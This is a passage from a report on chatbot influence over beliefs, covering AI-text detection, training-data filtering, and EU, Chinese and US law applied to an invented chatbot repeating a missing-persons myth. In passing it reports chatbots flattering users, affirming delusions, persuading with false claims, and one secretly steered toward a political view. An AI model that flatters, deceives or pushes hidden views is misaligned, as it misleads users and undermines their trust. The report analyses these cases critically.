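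The second possibility would make detectors less reliable every year. It has the same effect on estimates based on AI-preferred words, because both methods depend on differences between AI and human text. Suppose a phrase appears in half of all AI texts and 1% of human ones, making it 50 times as common in AI text. If people pick it up until it appears in 5% of their own writing, the ratio falls to ten. Companies can retrain their detectors, but they need recent writing that definitely had no AI help, which is increasingly hard to find.

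Supervised exams would be one source of text written without AI assistance. If a detector flagged a larger share of the essays students wrote by hand in 2026 than in 2019, the increase would have to come from a change in how students write. The same comparison would also measure how much AI text has influenced the way people write, which is otherwise hard to separate from pasted text.

Wikipedia's guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, as heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. Under the guideline, editors shouldn't reject text for its style alone. They should check whether it follows the site's content rules and look at the author's other recent edits. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend looking at drafts and revision histories before accusing a student.

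Screening also threatens privacy. Springer Nature warns that some detectors store the text people upload and train on it, so reviewers shouldn't give them unpublished manuscripts. The general-purpose models that now match specialised detectors can also often identify who wrote a human-written text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone.

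### Keeping AI text out of training data

Companies that train models can weaken the feedback loop by leaving AI-written text out of the training data. The simplest method is to use only text from before ChatGPT's release, but a model trained that way would know nothing about later events. A page's stated date also isn't always reliable. Desai and colleagues excluded some web text dated before 2022 because it seemed to have AI-written summaries attached. A copy archived at the time is safer than a page that only carries an old date.

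For newer text, a company can run a detector over everything it collects. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, at list prices. Checking a billion documents would cost $27 million or $376 million. A large developer would probably build a cheaper filter and accept more mistakes.

A filter for AI-written text helps less when people wrote some of the text that repeats the model's output. In the earlier illustration, support for a claim settled at 12% instead of 10% when half of the training text reflected the previous model's output. Suppose a filter removes 90% of AI-written text and nothing else. If AI wrote all of the text that reflects the model, support falls to 10.2%, and one-tenth of the bias remains. If people wrote two-fifths of that text in their own words, support falls only to about 10.9%, and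 nearly half of the bias remains.

Filtering also distorts the text that is left. If a company applied Pangram as Karr and colleagues did, it would discard more than a quarter of recent theology abstracts and almost no chemistry abstracts. It would also lose a great deal of writing by people who used AI only to correct their English. The next model would then have less information about what these groups think. A company can reduce this loss by giving suspected AI text less weight in training instead of deleting it.

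*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong and similar communities, would require people to improve AI-written text until it is worth reading and training on before posting it, unless they are sharing it as a sample of what a model wrote. This would keep careless output and obvious errors out of later models' training data. It might not remove the model's opinions, because an editor who shares an opinion, or has just adopted it from the draft, has no reason to cut it. The improved text would also be harder for a filter to recognise as AI-written.

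### Ideas in a person's own words

All these measures track text, but someone who has adopted an idea from a chatbot can express it without copying the chatbot's text. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people wrote advice that contained words and meaning from their own conversations with a model. Suppose one of them later writes to a newspaper in support of a view she took from a chatbot. She has no AI text to disclose, the editor has nothing to label, and a company collecting training data has no reason to exclude the letter.

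Models can sometimes recognise AI ideas in text that people wrote themselves. Desai and colleagues tested this on a small set of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories, while five other leading commercial models did so in 30% to 80%. A single opinion in a letter provides much less evidence than a story, which contains many plot choices that may be typical of a model. Many people who have never used a chatbot will also hold the same opinion.

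## What the law requires

Most laws that apply to chatbots regulate how a system behaves, how companies label its output, or who pays when someone gets hurt. Hardly any apply to the beliefs themselves. Suppose, for example, that an accident of training makes a chatbot repeat the common myth that people must wait 24 hours to report someone missing. In most places, the police accept a report at once. Over a year, 100,000 users ask the chatbot about missing people, and 8,000 of them end up believing the myth. About 5,000 would have believed it anyway, so the chatbot has misled about 3,000 people.

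### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans harmful manipulation and has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if four conditions are met together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
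2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each condition. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

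The first condition is easy to meet because it covers general-purpose chatbots as well as systems built for a single task. The Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from other requirements, but not from this ban.

The European Commission does not read "purposefully" in the second condition as requiring intent, although the word seems to. The ban can apply when a system has learned manipulative techniques from its training text, or because people's ratings rewarded them, even if no human wanted this. Flattery learned from ratings fits that description well, so the ban could in principle cover a case like Spiralism. But it does not cover manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider (the company that supplies the system) has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

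The Commission makes a similar allowance for false statements. A chatbot that generates false information by accident may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users about its limits and built in safeguards. The allowance is weaker for systems intended for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The 24-hour myth is an accidental error, so a careful provider could probably rely on the allowance.

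Under the third condition, the Act requires a distortion of behaviour that leads to a decision. The guidelines mention the forming of opinions and beliefs, but a change in belief alone isn't enough. A father who believes the myth and waits a day before calling the police has made a decision, while someone who believes it but never has to report anyone missing hasn't. An authority can assess whether the technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average person in the affected group, without having to prove that the distortion has already happened.

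The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on individuals must always be significant, and wider harm to society counts mainly in combination with harm to individuals. A chatbot that moved a million people's views on taxes by 2 points would therefore probably not meet this condition, even if the shift decided an election. This is a serious gap, because a single model's influence matters most when it has a small effect on many people.

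The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims and based on relevant, accurate information. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people with many factual claims, some of them false. Such persuasion doesn't fit that description very well, but it isn't clearly manipulation either. The Commission says authorities should interpret the Act's bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and a narrow reading favours the company in a doubtful case.

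A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that targets vulnerable groups with misinformation or hate speech, leading to radicalisation and possibly violence.

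A provider's knowledge can also matter, because the Commission asks whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. If the provider's own monitoring shows that users are waiting a day to report missing children, and it does nothing, it can hardly claim to have taken appropriate precautions. Failing to test or monitor a widely used chatbot could also count against a provider, though some providers might still decide it is safer not to look.

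### Labels and markings

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Organisations that use AI systems must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

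The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays one of these duties for older systems. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Newer systems have no grace period. The rest of Article 50 applies without this delay, as the law firm Cobalt also notes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

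These duties affect how people encounter an idea but don't require it to be true. The chatbot in the example can tell every user that it is an AI, mark every answer and still repeat the myth. Labels also seem to do little to reduce persuasion. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system professionally, so a Spiralist who posts a chatbot's manifesto on Reddit as a hobby has no duty to disclose that a chatbot wrote it.

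The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU also regulates the models behind chatbots. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses one if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

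Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the safety chapter must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and cyberattacks. A company has to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that companies must write scenarios showing how each risk could arise.

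The code comes closer than the ban to covering influence on a whole population. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, and it applies even if nobody has identified an injured user. But it describes strategic distortion aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which suggests that someone is deliberately using the model to cause it. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include an accidental false belief if it were serious enough. The 24-hour myth probably isn't. Each company is also the first to judge its own model, although since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the underlying duties.

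### China

China's rules regulate the content of ideas more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers the state, as well as false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. Providers must also take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public also need a security assessment.

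A Chinese official who wanted the chatbot to stop repeating the 24-hour myth would not have to show that anyone meant to mislead users or that a user came to harm, so China's system handles this example most easily of the three. The same power lets officials suppress true statements that embarrass the government, and they are unlikely to use it against false beliefs that suit the government.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover systems that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. It would have banned using misleading information or "emotional traps" to get users to make unreasonable decisions. It would also have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and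 required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ in detail, but the draft shows the regulator's aims. Those aims fit the Spiralist cases better than the 24-hour myth, which a user could pick up from a single matter-of-fact answer.

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to much AI-generated content and hidden labels to file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tag posts that AI generated or may have generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, so the rules cover private users, whom Europe's disclosure duty leaves out. But they don't cover someone who restates a chatbot's idea in her own words.

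### American companion laws and the federal order

The United States has no general federal law on chatbot influence, but some states regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social or emotional needs. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

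California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

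Both laws address dependence and self-harm, not false beliefs in general. A chatbot could remind a user every three hours that it is a machine and still affirm his false belief that he is a prophet. California's law also excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI" in the federal government. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers.

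The order governs what the government buys and does not apply to the chatbots companies offer the public. It could still affect those chatbots if a company changes its main model to win government contracts. If the government were buying a model, secretly instructing it to promote one side of a political issue, as happened with Grok and South Africa, would violate the neutrality principle. An unintended political lean would not violate the ban on intentional bias, but it might raise questions under the truth-seeking principle.

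### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may stop American lawmakers from going further. If a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a law against answers that express a particular idea would usually have to pass the courts' strictest test. Even false statements have considerable protection.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She let most of the claims go ahead, including some that treated the app as a defective product. She also accepted that the company could rely on its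 users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

Companies argue that a model's answers reflect its developers' choices, and that users have a right to read those answers whatever their source. Opponents reply that the law protects speech because someone means to express something by it, and that nobody meant the particular sentences a model produces. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies can be expressing themselves when they select and arrange posts. It left open whether the same is true when software does this purely according to users' behaviour, so much about chatbots is still open to argument.

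Whether courts treat a chatbot like a book or like an appliance could decide who pays when someone is harmed by believing a false answer. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Users will rarely win a case over a chatbot's false answer if courts apply the same reasoning. If courts instead treat the chatbot like an appliance, they will examine its design, including whether the developer tested it properly.

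Defamation law applies only to falsehoods about an identifiable person or organisation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors. The only person who had seen the answer had not believed it, and Walters had suffered no loss.

### Where the invented case escapes

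The main rules require quite different kinds of proof:

| Rule | Intent? | Harm to an individual? | Causation? | The 24-hour myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Not required | Significant, actual or likely | A plausible link | Probably escapes if the provider took precautions |
| EU transparency duties | Not required | Not required | Not required | Escapes, because a labelled answer can be false |
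| EU code of practice | Not required, but the definition suggests strategic use | Not required | The company estimates the risk | Probably too minor |
| China's 2023 measures | Not required | Not required | Not required | Officials can demand a correction |
| California and New York companion laws | Not required | Only for private lawsuits in California | Only for those lawsuits | Escapes |
| US federal order, neutrality principle | Required | Not required | Not required | Escapes |
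| US lawsuit for negligence | Not required | Required | Required for each person | Escapes unless someone comes to harm and can prove why |

Proof of causation is especially difficult in the last row. In an American civil case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Of the 8,000 users who believe the myth, about 3,000 do so because of the chatbot. For a believer about whom nothing else is known, the chance that the chatbot is responsible is:

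(8,000 − 5,000) / 8,000 = 37.5%

This is below 50%, so none of the 8,000 could win on statistics alone, even though the chatbot certainly misled thousands of them. The chance reaches 50% only if believers are twice as common among users as they would have been without the chatbot. A user's own case would be much stronger if a transcript showed her saying she had always thought the police come at once, and then changing her mind.

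A regulator is in a better position because it can rely on evidence about groups of people. A randomised experiment with the chatbot would be good evidence of the "plausible" link that the European Commission requires, even though the experiment could not identify any individual victim.

The legal outcome also depends on what people are led to believe. If the chatbot instead persuaded people to replace their blood-pressure tablets with a herbal supplement, the physical harm would be serious and foreseeable, and the provider would find it much harder to argue that its precautions were appropriate. If it convinced them that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat, nobody would make an important decision because of it, so a claim under the European ban and an American lawsuit would both fail, even if millions of people believed it.

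### A duty to report effects on belief

Some people want to close this gap by making companies measure how their models change beliefs and publish the results. Users rarely notice the influence, and the harm to each may be too small for a lawsuit. Companies also hold most of the evidence. A duty to report wouldn't forbid any idea, and it would let journalists and voters see whether a popular chatbot was moving its users' beliefs in one direction.

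The opposing fear is that such reports would help governments control ideas. Somebody has to choose which beliefs to measure, and that choice implies that some of them are a problem. A minister who learns that chatbots make users more critical of a war could privately pressure the companies without passing a law. Companies might also make their models avoid controversial subjects to have nothing awkward to report. China's rules and the American order on "woke AI" are evidence that very different kinds of government want to influence what models tell people.

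Kulveit and colleagues share this fear, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* they also call for better ways to measure AI's growing role in culture.

American courts might reject a broad duty to report. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Courts have been more willing to accept a duty to state plain facts about a product.

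A narrow duty would avoid much of the danger. The law could require companies to test each major model on paid volunteers, using a fixed list of questions from a body independent of the government. Companies would report how far the volunteers' opinions moved and in which direction, without saying which opinion was right. No official would see what any user believed. The tests would miss topics not on the list and beliefs that develop over months of private conversation.

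### Access to conversation data

Finding unexpected influence requires access to real conversations, and outsiders mostly depend on companies for that access. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the company chose the research groups and controlled the data. A law could require companies to provide access, with an independent body choosing the researchers and approving their questions while the conversations stay on the company's computers. The researchers would also need a way to check the company's classifications.

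Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. It applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot, or a service it is part of, as very large. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give researchers similar access to social media data, but Congress has not passed it.

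Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. The European Union's 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works, preserve data and let officials inspect its premises. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. However, it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so researchers do not gain a general right to study the data.

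Users can also export their own conversations and donate them to researchers. This needs no new law and lets users decide whether to share, but volunteers may differ from other users, as may the people who posted publicly about Spiralism. Courts can also force disclosure. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this threatened users' privacy. Removing names doesn't always prevent identification, because people describe their own lives in these conversations.

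### Enforcement so far

Authorities in the EU have been able to fine companies for banned practices since August 2025, but none appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will. The office can also accept a company's promises and make them binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to comply.

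Older laws have produced more results. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, mainly for processing data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the 24-hour myth, but it ended without a finding about what users believed.

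In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. China's internet regulator reported in June 2025 that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. The campaign covered many kinds of misuse, including face-swapping apps and unlabelled content, so the figure doesn't show how often officials acted because a chatbot had changed what people believed.
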